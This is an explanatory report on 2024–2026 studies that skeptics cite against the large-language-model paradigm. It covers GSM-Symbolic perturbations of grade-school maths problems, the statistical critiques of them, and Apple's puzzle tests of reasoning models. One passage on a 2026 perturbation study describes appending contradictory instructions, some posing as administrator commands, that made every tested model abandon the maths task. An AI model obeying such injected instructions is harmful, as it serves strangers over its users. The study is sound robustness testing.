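# Results from 2024 to 2026 cited as evidence against the current AI paradigm

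## The skeptical claims and what a test result can show about them

Large language models are neural networks that generate text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in them, largely because they expect further work along the same lines to lead to general, human-level AI. Skeptics of that expectation cited a number of studies, experiments and product launches from 2024 to 2026 as evidence against it. Models lost accuracy on school maths problems when researchers changed the names and numbers. Experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. AI agents, which are models that use tools to take many steps toward a goal, ran small shops at a loss. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after a long wait, struck many users as a modest step. Critics replied that some of the measurements were faulty,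 that newer models soon did better, or that the skeptics had concluded far too much from the results.

### The current paradigm

Under the current paradigm, developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections vary in strength. Whenever the network predicts the data wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts those strengths a little. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model with broad knowledge.

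Post-training then refines the base model. The most important technique here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards desirable outputs and penalises the rest. The reward sometimes reflects human raters' preferences. For maths and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right, which lets developers train the model on far more attempts than human raters could grade.

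Until 2024 most progress came from making pre-training bigger. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Such systems are usually called reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average on the AIME, a maths exam for the strongest American high-school students, while o1 solved 74%. Accuracy also rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question, so developers could scale up both of these as well as the size of the model and the amount of text.

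Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews the field every year, dates the "reasoning" boom to that release. He quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who explains that when rewards are automatically verifiable, models develop strategies that look like reasoning without anyone programming them to. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers of all the major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. So an argument from early 2024 about how these systems learn concerns an older training method than the one used since, though both belong to the same paradigm.

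### Three claims

Skeptics make at least three separate claims, about how models work, how fast they improve, and what they are worth. People often conflate these claims in public debate, but evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The skeptical claim about how models work is that they match patterns and do not reason beyond their training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, stated it carefully in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (March 2024), where he describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so it can produce combinations that look new but cannot guarantee even a memorised answer. His group had tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on planning problems such as stacking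 blocks in a required order, and at best about 30% of its plans were correct. When the group disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, accuracy collapsed, though ordinary planning software can still solve the disguised problems.

Kambhampati grants that spotting patterns in reasoning problems is valuable, but reserves the word "reasoning" for cases where the solver can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct. Much human problem-solving would not meet that standard either. He also thinks models are useful for generating candidate plans, provided that separate, reliable software checks them.

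Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has made a broader version of the claim since 1998. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, his response to a paper that Apple researchers published in June 2025, he writes that neural networks can generalise within the range of their training data, but that their generalisations tend to break down outside it. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he describes an early experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers in binary notation. The networks succeeded on some even numbers that were not in their training data, but failed on odd numbers. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training data had no examples from which the networks could learn to handle a final 1.

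In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus now concedes that networks handle such shifts somewhat better than they did in 1998, though he still calls them the core challenge. Given that improvement, the dispute is about how far beyond its training data a model can go. Outsiders have trouble measuring this because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers disclose little about what their training data contain.

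The claim about the rate of progress is that scaling brings diminishing returns. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, told an audience while still at Meta that "Scaling is saturating", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. In May 2025 he said that just scaling up language models will never produce human-level AI, according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April 2026, he called the industry's bet that it will "complete BS". Marcus made a similar case in a Royal Society keynote in October 2025. The industry relies on "scaling laws", regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports Marcus's argument that these are observations about past models, like Moore's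 law for computer chips, and are not guaranteed to continue.

This claim combines a measurable assertion, that each additional dollar or chip now yields less improvement, with a forecast that no amount of scaling will reach human-level AI. LeCun's reasons for the forecast have little to do with measured returns. He thinks a system needs an internal model of how the world responds to actions, and that it must learn this model from video, sound and other sensory data as well as text. He would presumably still expect scaling to fall short of human-level AI even if performance kept rising on schedule.

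The measurable claim also needs care, because returns to scale have always diminished in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising steadily against computing power on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the computing power, say by ten. Equal gains in accuracy therefore require ever larger additions of computing power, even while the trend holds. A skeptic must also show that gains have fallen below this trend or that nobody can afford the next such increase in computing power.

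People who agree on the facts also interpret them differently. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, written two weeks after the GPT-5 launch, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport describes a stall. He compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and says the industry began tuning the cars it had when bigger factories stopped producing much better ones. Bengio and colleagues describe the same move from pre-training to post-training and longer computation at the time of use, but they call the resulting gains significant. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Much of the disagreement is about whether the move to reinforcement learning was a retreat or simply the next thing to scale.

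The remaining claim is that the economic value of AI falls far short of the promises. Newport gives the example of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies calling the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, whatever the test scores. Marcus has been giving warnings since August 2023 and repeats them in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), a post of 13 November. It says that prices have fallen, competition has grown, profits "remain elusive", and a "raft of studies" has found no return on investment. He admits that he misjudged how long investors would keep valuations high.

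Marcus expects companies that sell AI to make thin profits mainly because they all train similar models on similar data, so none can hold a lead and all must cut prices. That could happen even with excellent models, and customers would get the savings. His other reason is that models are too unreliable to be worth their cost. This is a claim about what models can do, and the relevant evidence is studies of the firms that use them.

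### Three questions to ask of a result

Suppose researchers ask a model to write next month's staff rota for each of 100 hospital wards, following ten rules about rest days and night shifts. The model produces 30 valid rotas, human planners produce 85, and a newspaper reports that AI cannot plan. The 100 rota-writing tasks and the rule for scoring them form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems.

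A poor result may reflect a flaw in the measurement. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every model has an output limit, the most tokens it can write in one answer. A reasoning model's intermediate steps usually count toward this limit. If the rotas for the biggest wards exceed it, the answers will be cut off, and the researchers may mistake this for a failure to plan. In June 2025, Willison raised this possibility about puzzles that testers can lengthen until even reasoning models run out of tokens.

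Chance also affects scores. A score of 30 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values given the data, of roughly 21% to 39%. A rival model that scores 35 on the same wards might be no better. Testing on four times as many wards would halve the interval's width.

Other errors make models look more capable than they are. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. Kambhampati compares it to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have revealed how a candidate thinks but now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. He also warns about testers who keep prompting a model until it gets the answer right, likening them to the handler of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people who knew the answer. Even without these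 errors, a high score may mislead, since Bengio and colleagues find that systems often do worse in real use than in tests. Checking the measurement can therefore strengthen a skeptical result as well as weaken it.

Claims about usefulness require a different kind of test, one that measures people. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether planners finish sooner with the model's help. If planners choose when to use it, they may use it for the most difficult wards, which would make the model seem to slow them down. A randomized trial assigns wards by chance to be planned with or without the model, so the difficult ones are split about equally. If the trial found planners 10% slower with the model, with a confidence interval from 30% slower to 10% faster, the data would be compatible with both a serious slowdown and a small gain.

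A test result may not hold for later systems. Suppose a new model writes 90 valid rotas a year later. The original finding would still be true of the old model, but it would no longer support the headline about AI in general. Changes this large can happen within a year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025, according to Transformer. The researchers would still need to rule out contamination by trying the new model on wards they had never published. Even then, a skeptic who holds the pattern-matching claim could reply that the new training data contained more rotas. The reply may be right, but if skeptics can give it after every success, no result could ever count against their claim. It is convincing only when they say beforehand which tasks lie outside the training data.

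A test result may show a limit of the paradigm, or only of one model, tool or test. Suppose the researchers return to the old model and change its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. They add a small program that checks each rota against the ten rules and sends back the violations, and the model now produces 95 valid rotas. Its weakness was in checking its own work, and the program made up for it. Marcus and Kambhampati would give much of the credit to the program, and they would have a point if the claim is about what the network does unaided, but the distinction doesn't matter to a hospital that just needs valid rotas.

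Test settings can change a score a lot, even without outside tools. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with a single attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts.

If the paradigm itself were the limit, models from several companies would fail in the same way. Larger models and longer training would not help, a reasonable harness would not fix the failure, and somebody could explain it from the way these systems learn. Kambhampati offers such an explanation, though he wrote it six months before o1, when reinforcement learning on checkable answers was not yet standard. Marcus credits him with being perhaps the first to show that o1 had the same kind of weakness, so the newer training method does not by itself refute his argument.

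*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, sets out the usual form of the skeptical argument. Its proponents concede that models do impressive things in practice, show that they fail on a simple problem, and conclude that the impressive performance was an illusion produced by memorised examples or rules of thumb. One of the essay's examples of a task that models cannot do is multiplying two ten-digit numbers. Failing at this shows that a model has not learned a fully general method of multiplication, but researchers would have to test separately how well it can plan a hospital rota.

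## Grade-school maths problems with altered names, numbers and clauses

Grade-school maths gave skeptics one of their best-known examples of models failing at a simple task. In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that language models often lose accuracy on rewritten versions of problems they can already solve. Most of the team worked at Apple, and they presented the paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The paper drew millions of views, according to an early critique by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024).

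Perturbation studies change the details of known problems and check whether accuracy holds. Apple's team started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Developers have used it to compare models since 2021, so there is a real risk that models have been trained on its test questions. The team turned 100 of those questions into templates, replacing names, foods, currencies and numbers with blanks. They set a range for each number and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number.

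Filling in each template 50 times produced 5,000 new questions, arranged in 50 sets of 100, with one version of every original problem in each set. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, followed by the question.

### New names and numbers

The team tested 25 models. Four were closed models from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and an early version of o1. The other 21 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and all of these were small by the standards of the time. Twenty-two models scored lower on the rewritten problems than on the 100 originals, and 16 of them lost between 3 and 8 percentage points. GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. The other three models scored higher on the rewritten problems.

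The two largest changes in Apple's results look unreliable. Google's Gemma-7b fell from 50% to 25.6%, and Meta's Llama3-8b rose from 61% to 74.6%. Each model also has a version trained further to follow instructions, and Apple's table gives both versions exactly the same score on the rewritten problems, although their scores on the originals differ. The identical scores are probably an error in the table. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Gemma-7b scored 48% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, while Llama3-8b fell from 55% to 47.4%. The median change in Apple's table, a loss of about 6 points, is a better summary than either extreme.

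Scores also varied from one set to another. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and around 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered the average and made scores vary more than changing only the names, which left scores close to those on the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues find even the variation from names alone concerning, because they would not expect it from a pupil who understood the maths.

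One proposed explanation for the drops in scores is contamination. Another is that models match each question to similar ones from training, so a small change can lead to a worse match. Contamination would mean that the published GSM8K scores were too high. Unlike the matching explanation, though, it would leave open the possibility that models solve new problems by a sound method, only less often than people thought.

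### Whether the falls are larger than chance

Ivanova and colleagues argue that most of the drops in score in Apple's data could be chance. Phi-3.5-mini's results show why the two sides disagree. The model scored 88% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% across the 50 new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the 88% as exact and tests whether the average of the 50 new scores differs from it. That average is precise to within about a point either way, so the 5.9-point gap looks far too large to be chance.

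But the 88% comes from a single run through 100 questions. For 88 correct answers out of 100, the usual calculation puts the true accuracy between about 80% and 93%, a range that includes 82.1%. Using a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores, Ivanova and colleagues found that 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of those four are Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, the models with the doubtful entries in the table.

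They also tested the models as a group, because many small drops in performance can together be good evidence. Versions of the same model tend to fail together, so they picked seven models that were reasonably independent. The seven largest models did significantly worse on the rewritten problems at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and the evidence from a selection of smaller models was somewhat weaker.

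Mirzadeh and colleagues reply in an appendix that they view reasoning differently from their critics. They give the example of a pupil who can do all grade-school questions and no high-school ones, sitting an exam with ten of each. The pupil will score 50%, but modelling each answer as a coin toss would be misleading, because the same ten answers will be right every time. Likewise, they argue, a true reasoner who solves a problem about one child should solve it about another, so any variation after a change of names counts against the model. They show that Gemma2-9b does not meet this standard and say that other models behave similarly. They concede that the falls in accuracy are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

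This reply has some merit, because a model that solves a problem and then fails it when a name changes is not applying its method reliably. But inconsistency is a different finding from the paper's best-known claim, that accuracy falls on new versions, which suggested that the old scores were inflated. A model can be inconsistent without its average accuracy falling, and people are inconsistent too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that human performance varies but believe it varies extremely little on such easy questions, and they give no measurements of this.

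Earlier critics had only Apple's published averages. Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open-weight models themselves, so they knew which questions each model got right. They left out the four OpenAI models because of cost and practicality, and one Microsoft model because they could not get it to run properly.

Their analysis uses a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for data that come in related groups. Here the groups are the 100 templates. Fifty versions of one problem do not provide as much information as 50 unrelated problems, because a model that finds one version easy will probably find the others easy as well. In simplified form, their equation is

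log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of being a rewritten version + difficulty of this template

The method accounts for the difficulty of each template and estimates whether rewriting the problems lowers the odds of success, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. To see how much the estimate depends on which problems Apple picked, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and repeated the calculation. They did this 2,000 times for each model and counted the effect as significant if almost all the estimates were in the same direction.

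Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, and all eight scored lower. Testing 20 models at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm even if rewriting the problems makes no difference. After the researchers corrected for this, the only significant change left was for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose score fell from 60% to 39.7%.

The other 19 models may also have been affected, because with only 100 original problems, a drop of 5 points in a single model is hard to distinguish from chance. In the new data, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the rewritten versions, and the average drop was 5.3 points, against 5.9 for the same models in Apple's table. The drop therefore seems to be real for these models on these questions, but small. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easier numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions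 for that reason alone.

There is good evidence that the original problems had easier numbers. Ivanova and colleagues had already noticed that in Apple's example template, the original problem had a total of 62 and an answer of 14, while the template drew totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it could never have produced the original. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original and 82.1% of the time with Apple's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost. However, the calculation covers a single template, and for the instruction-trained Llama3-8b it gave a difference of only 0.8 points.

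Długosz and colleagues checked the whole collection and found that the rewritten problems contain systematically larger numbers. They then scored the size of each question's numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits. A question containing 20 and 300 scores about 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8, and every extra digit adds about one. When they included this score in the equation, four of the eight falls were no longer significant.

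Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors as an explanation for the fall in scores and thought them unimportant. They extracted the equations from the answers of the instruction-trained Gemma2-9b and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the rewritten problems. In four-step solutions, a difference of that size would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but its score fell by 8 points in Apple's table. So for this model arithmetic explains part of the fall but probably not all of it.

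Długosz and colleagues helped to separate the causes by asking models to write a short program and letting a computer do the calculations. Phi-2, which had lost 20 points on the rewritten problems, now scored 66.6% on them and 63% on the originals. It could evidently set up the new problems as well as the old ones but struggled with the arithmetic. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, a model trained for maths, the only explanation the researchers found was that the models were repeating patterns from training. Apple's hypothesis may therefore be right about some of the models, but it does not hold for all 25.

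### Added clauses

Apple's team also made the problems longer by adding clauses. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. A second takes 25% off bills of more than $10, which brings the cost to $18.

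The results separate the models far more clearly than new names and numbers do. These are some of the accuracies that Mirzadeh and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
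| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that as they add clauses, accuracy falls faster and scores vary more from one set to the next. They take both as signs that models search for a matching pattern, which is harder to find for a longer problem.

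Ivanova and colleagues reply that the growing variation follows from the falling accuracy. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, its score on a set of 100 will typically differ from its average by about 2 points, just by chance. At 50%, the typical difference is about 5 points. They add that more clauses mean more calculations, and so more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a three-step problem correctly 94% of the time and a six-step problem 89% of the time, even if it understands both perfectly.

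However, errors of that size are too small to explain the weaker models' losses. Gemma2-9b-it got 97.1% of its equations right on the problems with two added clauses, against 98.3% on the ordinary rewritten problems. Even over ten steps, that difference would lower its score by about 10 points, but the score fell by 37. The model must also have been choosing the wrong calculations, which is a failure of reasoning in the ordinary sense. Some drop is to be expected, though, since longer problems are harder for people too.

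The better models' results matter more for the debate about the paradigm. With two added clauses, GPT-4o lost 7 points and o1-preview lost none. Both come from the same paradigm as Gemma2-9b-it, and o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models. Apple's team trained Phi-3.5 further on 10,000 problems with one added clause. It improved slightly on those problems and got worse on problems with two. The team concluded that more training data would not help models reason better. This is a lot to infer from one small model, when their own table shows that o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning, coped with the longer problems.

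### Irrelevant remarks

Accuracy fell most on the last of Apple's tests, GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), which adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question asks how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8b both subtracted five and answered 185.

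GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary rewritten problems to 63.1% on those with added remarks. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 88.3% to 30% for Gemma2-27b-it. Phi-3-mini, which had scored 85% on the original problems, scored 18% on those with remarks. Ivanova and colleagues, who criticized the other results, found that every model did significantly worse with the remarks, and they consider this the most interesting part of the paper.

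One question gives the prices of erasers, notebooks and paper and asks how much Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models turn each remark into a calculation because they learned from problems in which every piece of information was needed.

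Critics argued that a teacher who mentions that some kiwis were small may want the pupil to leave them out, since there seems to be no other reason to mention their size. On this view, a model that subtracts the five small kiwis may be inferring the same intention, and the test measures how models handle unclear questions.

Apple's team ran an experiment that helps show whether models make these errors because they are unsure of the question-setter's intention, although the team did not design it for that purpose. They replaced the eight worked examples with eight that also contained an irrelevant remark, which the solution ignored. If a model were only unsure of the intention, these examples should have taught it that such remarks do not matter. Llama3-8b did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so uncertainty about intentions is a poor explanation for the errors of these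 two small models. Stronger models may learn better from such examples.

In March 2026 other researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and published the results in an online post. Apple had not released its NoOp questions, so they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write an irrelevant remark for each of 1,000 rewritten problems, using Apple's published examples as a guide. Of the results, 945 were usable. On the full set, the loss of accuracy was very close to the one Apple had reported.

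They then had two language models, Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, check whether each remark was irrelevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant. On those 117 questions the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. The set is too small to rule out a loss of a few points, but it does rule out a loss close to the 32 points that GPT-4o lost in Apple's test. An extra number is evidently not enough to cause GPT-4o's errors, so they must depend on the remark's content.

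The re-run is much weaker evidence that Apple's questions were unfair, because it used language models to decide which remarks were irrelevant. Suppose a model wrongly treats last year's prices as relevant to today's bill. It will use that remark and answer incorrectly when tested, and it will label the same remark ambiguous and remove the question when used as a checker. The check would then remove exactly the questions that models get wrong, and the remaining ones would show no loss of accuracy. Using a checker from a different company reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because companies train their models on similar text.

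The examples from the re-run give some reason for concern. The checker rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month" and another that bags used to hold 8 kilograms "last season". Both resemble the inflation remark in Liam's problem, which most people would recognise as irrelevant to what he pays now. Yet it accepted a remark that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, in a problem about a later month, so the difference between the accepted and rejected remarks is not obvious. The two checkers also disagreed a good deal. One accepted 12% of the remarks and the other 36%, and their agreement scored 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The loss was indistinguishable from zero on either selection, so the result does not depend on which checker was right, but both could be making the same kind of mistake.

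Researchers could settle most of this by giving the 945 questions to adults, seeing which remarks they act on, and counting a model's answer as a mistake only where people reliably ignore the remark. Until then, the size of the failure in GPT-4o and its successors remains uncertain. Apple could also release its own questions, so that others could see how many resemble Liam's bill and how many are ambiguous.

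### Perturbation studies from 2026

Newer work suggests that irrelevant material no longer easily disrupts the better models, but that other changes still cause failures. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) takes the 100 problems that Apple used and alters them in seven ways, each at up to five levels. Six of the alterations leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrases, typing errors, odd formatting, irrelevant sentences, long padding and contradictory instructions. The seventh makes the question impossible to answer, so the right response is to object. After automatic checks, 4,473 questions remained.

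Golsefid tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, and defined "collapse" as accuracy below 80% of a model's score on the unaltered problems. Irrelevant sentences caused only GPT-4o-mini to collapse. The reasoning model o4-mini solved 98% of the unaltered problems and scored about 97% on those with irrelevant sentences, the latter on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered questions. These sentences also had to pass a check by a language model, so this result has the same weakness as the re-run of Apple's test.

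Golsefid appended contradictory instructions that ranged from mild suggestions to commands claiming to come from an administrator, and all four models collapsed at some level of forcefulness. The two strongest models collapsed only at the most forceful level, while GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the second. This is a serious problem for anyone who lets a model read text written by strangers. It is weak evidence about mathematical reasoning, because a model can know how to solve a problem and still follow an instruction to do something else.

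The results on unanswerable questions are closer to the skeptics' concern. Models objected to more than 90% of the questions that lacked necessary information. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary problems, objected 47% of the time. Better training in maths had evidently not taught the stronger models to check whether a question made sense. That fits the explanation Mirzadeh and colleagues gave for the kiwi errors, since a model trained on well-formed problems has had little need to check for flawed ones.

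These figures may be unreliable because Golsefid used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers to the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the four models tested, and it almost never flagged an impossible premise in its own answers. It may be better at detecting an objection in another model's answer than at raising one, but Golsefid accepts that the grader could be biased and recommends checking a sample of the grades against human judgements. None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the results do not show whether the best current models still make these mistakes.

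Golsefid's review lists other alterations that have lowered scores. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reduced accuracy on deductive problems by more than 30% by changing the order of the premises. In 2025, Sun and colleagues gradually increased the severity of a single kind of change and saw accuracy fall by as much as 52%. Zhang and colleagues re-tested models in 2024 while controlling for contamination, and attributed part of the drop to memorised problems. That supports Apple's suspicion that the public GSM8K scores were somewhat too high, regardless of why models failed the kiwi problem.

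## Apple's test of reasoning models on puzzles of increasing length

Eight months after GSM-Symbolic, an Apple team with several of the same members tested reasoning another way, by making puzzles longer while keeping their rules the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that even reasoning models went from solving most puzzles to solving almost none once the puzzles passed a certain size. Marcus wrote about the paper in The Guardian, and The Wall Street Journal also covered it. Critics published rebuttals within days, and other researchers were still using the same puzzles in 2026. Researchers disagree about whether the models can't reason through a long problem or just make occasional mistakes, which will spoil almost any answer that is long enough.

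### The puzzles and the models

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual maths tests. Human contestants did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but the models did worse, so the team suspected that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. Researchers can make puzzles of any size and check every move with a simulator.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers stand in a line on either side of an empty space and must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour, but it can't move backwards.

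In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two or three people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, taking only the top block from a stack each time. Kambhampati's group had tested GPT-4 on this kind of puzzle.

The team mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, the ordinary model R1 was built on. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt succeeded only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. The models had no tools, so they could not write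 and run a program.

### Where accuracy collapsed

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models sometimes found the right answer early and then kept reasoning. Claude solved a two-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then went over the same solution six more times. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero.

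The size at which this happened varied a great deal from one puzzle to another:

| Puzzle | Fewest moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks | 2^*n* − 1 | Decline at 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves); R1 near zero at 9 |
| Checker Jumping, *n* of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, *n* pairs | Roughly proportional to *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
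| Blocks World, *n* blocks | Roughly proportional to *n* | R1 at 44% with 4 blocks, near zero at 30 |

Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. If so, a puzzle's difficulty for a model depends on its training data as well as on the number of moves. Kambhampati and Marcus had made a similar argument.

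The team also counted the tokens models used for intermediate steps. The count rose as the puzzles grew, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their output limits. The fall was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a built-in limit, because a model that uses fewer tokens on a harder problem will not benefit from being allowed more.

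In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, this was the standard recursive procedure of moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to its destination, then moving the others on top of it. The models only had to follow instructions, yet their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected following a method to take much less work than finding one, so they concluded that models have trouble both discovering logical steps and carrying them out.

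The same experiment on Checker Jumping is less informative because the model still had to search for the solution. The procedure in that prompt was to try every possible move and back up at dead ends.

### How small errors add up

A model that makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, will solve a tower of *n* disks with probability *p* raised to the power 2^*n* − 1. The exponent doubles with every disk, so accuracy falls steeply even if the model is no worse at any single move:

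| Disks | Moves | Success if 99.9% of moves are right | Success if 99% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | effectively zero |

R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers, the rate this formula gives for a model that gets about 99.3% of its moves right. At nine disks, the same model would succeed about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts. The results would probably look like a collapse between eight and nine disks, even though the model was just as accurate on each move.

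Apple's data on where the models went wrong fit this account fairly well. On ten disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves, and on eight disks after 40 to 50 of the 255. Shojaee and colleagues correctly cite these early failures as evidence that the models had not run out of output space. But a model that gets 1% of its moves wrong will on average make its first mistake around move 100, however long the puzzle is.

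They also find it inconsistent that Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Chance could explain some of this. If each move has a 1% chance of error, about one attempt in ten fails within the first ten moves, and about one in ten gets past move 230.

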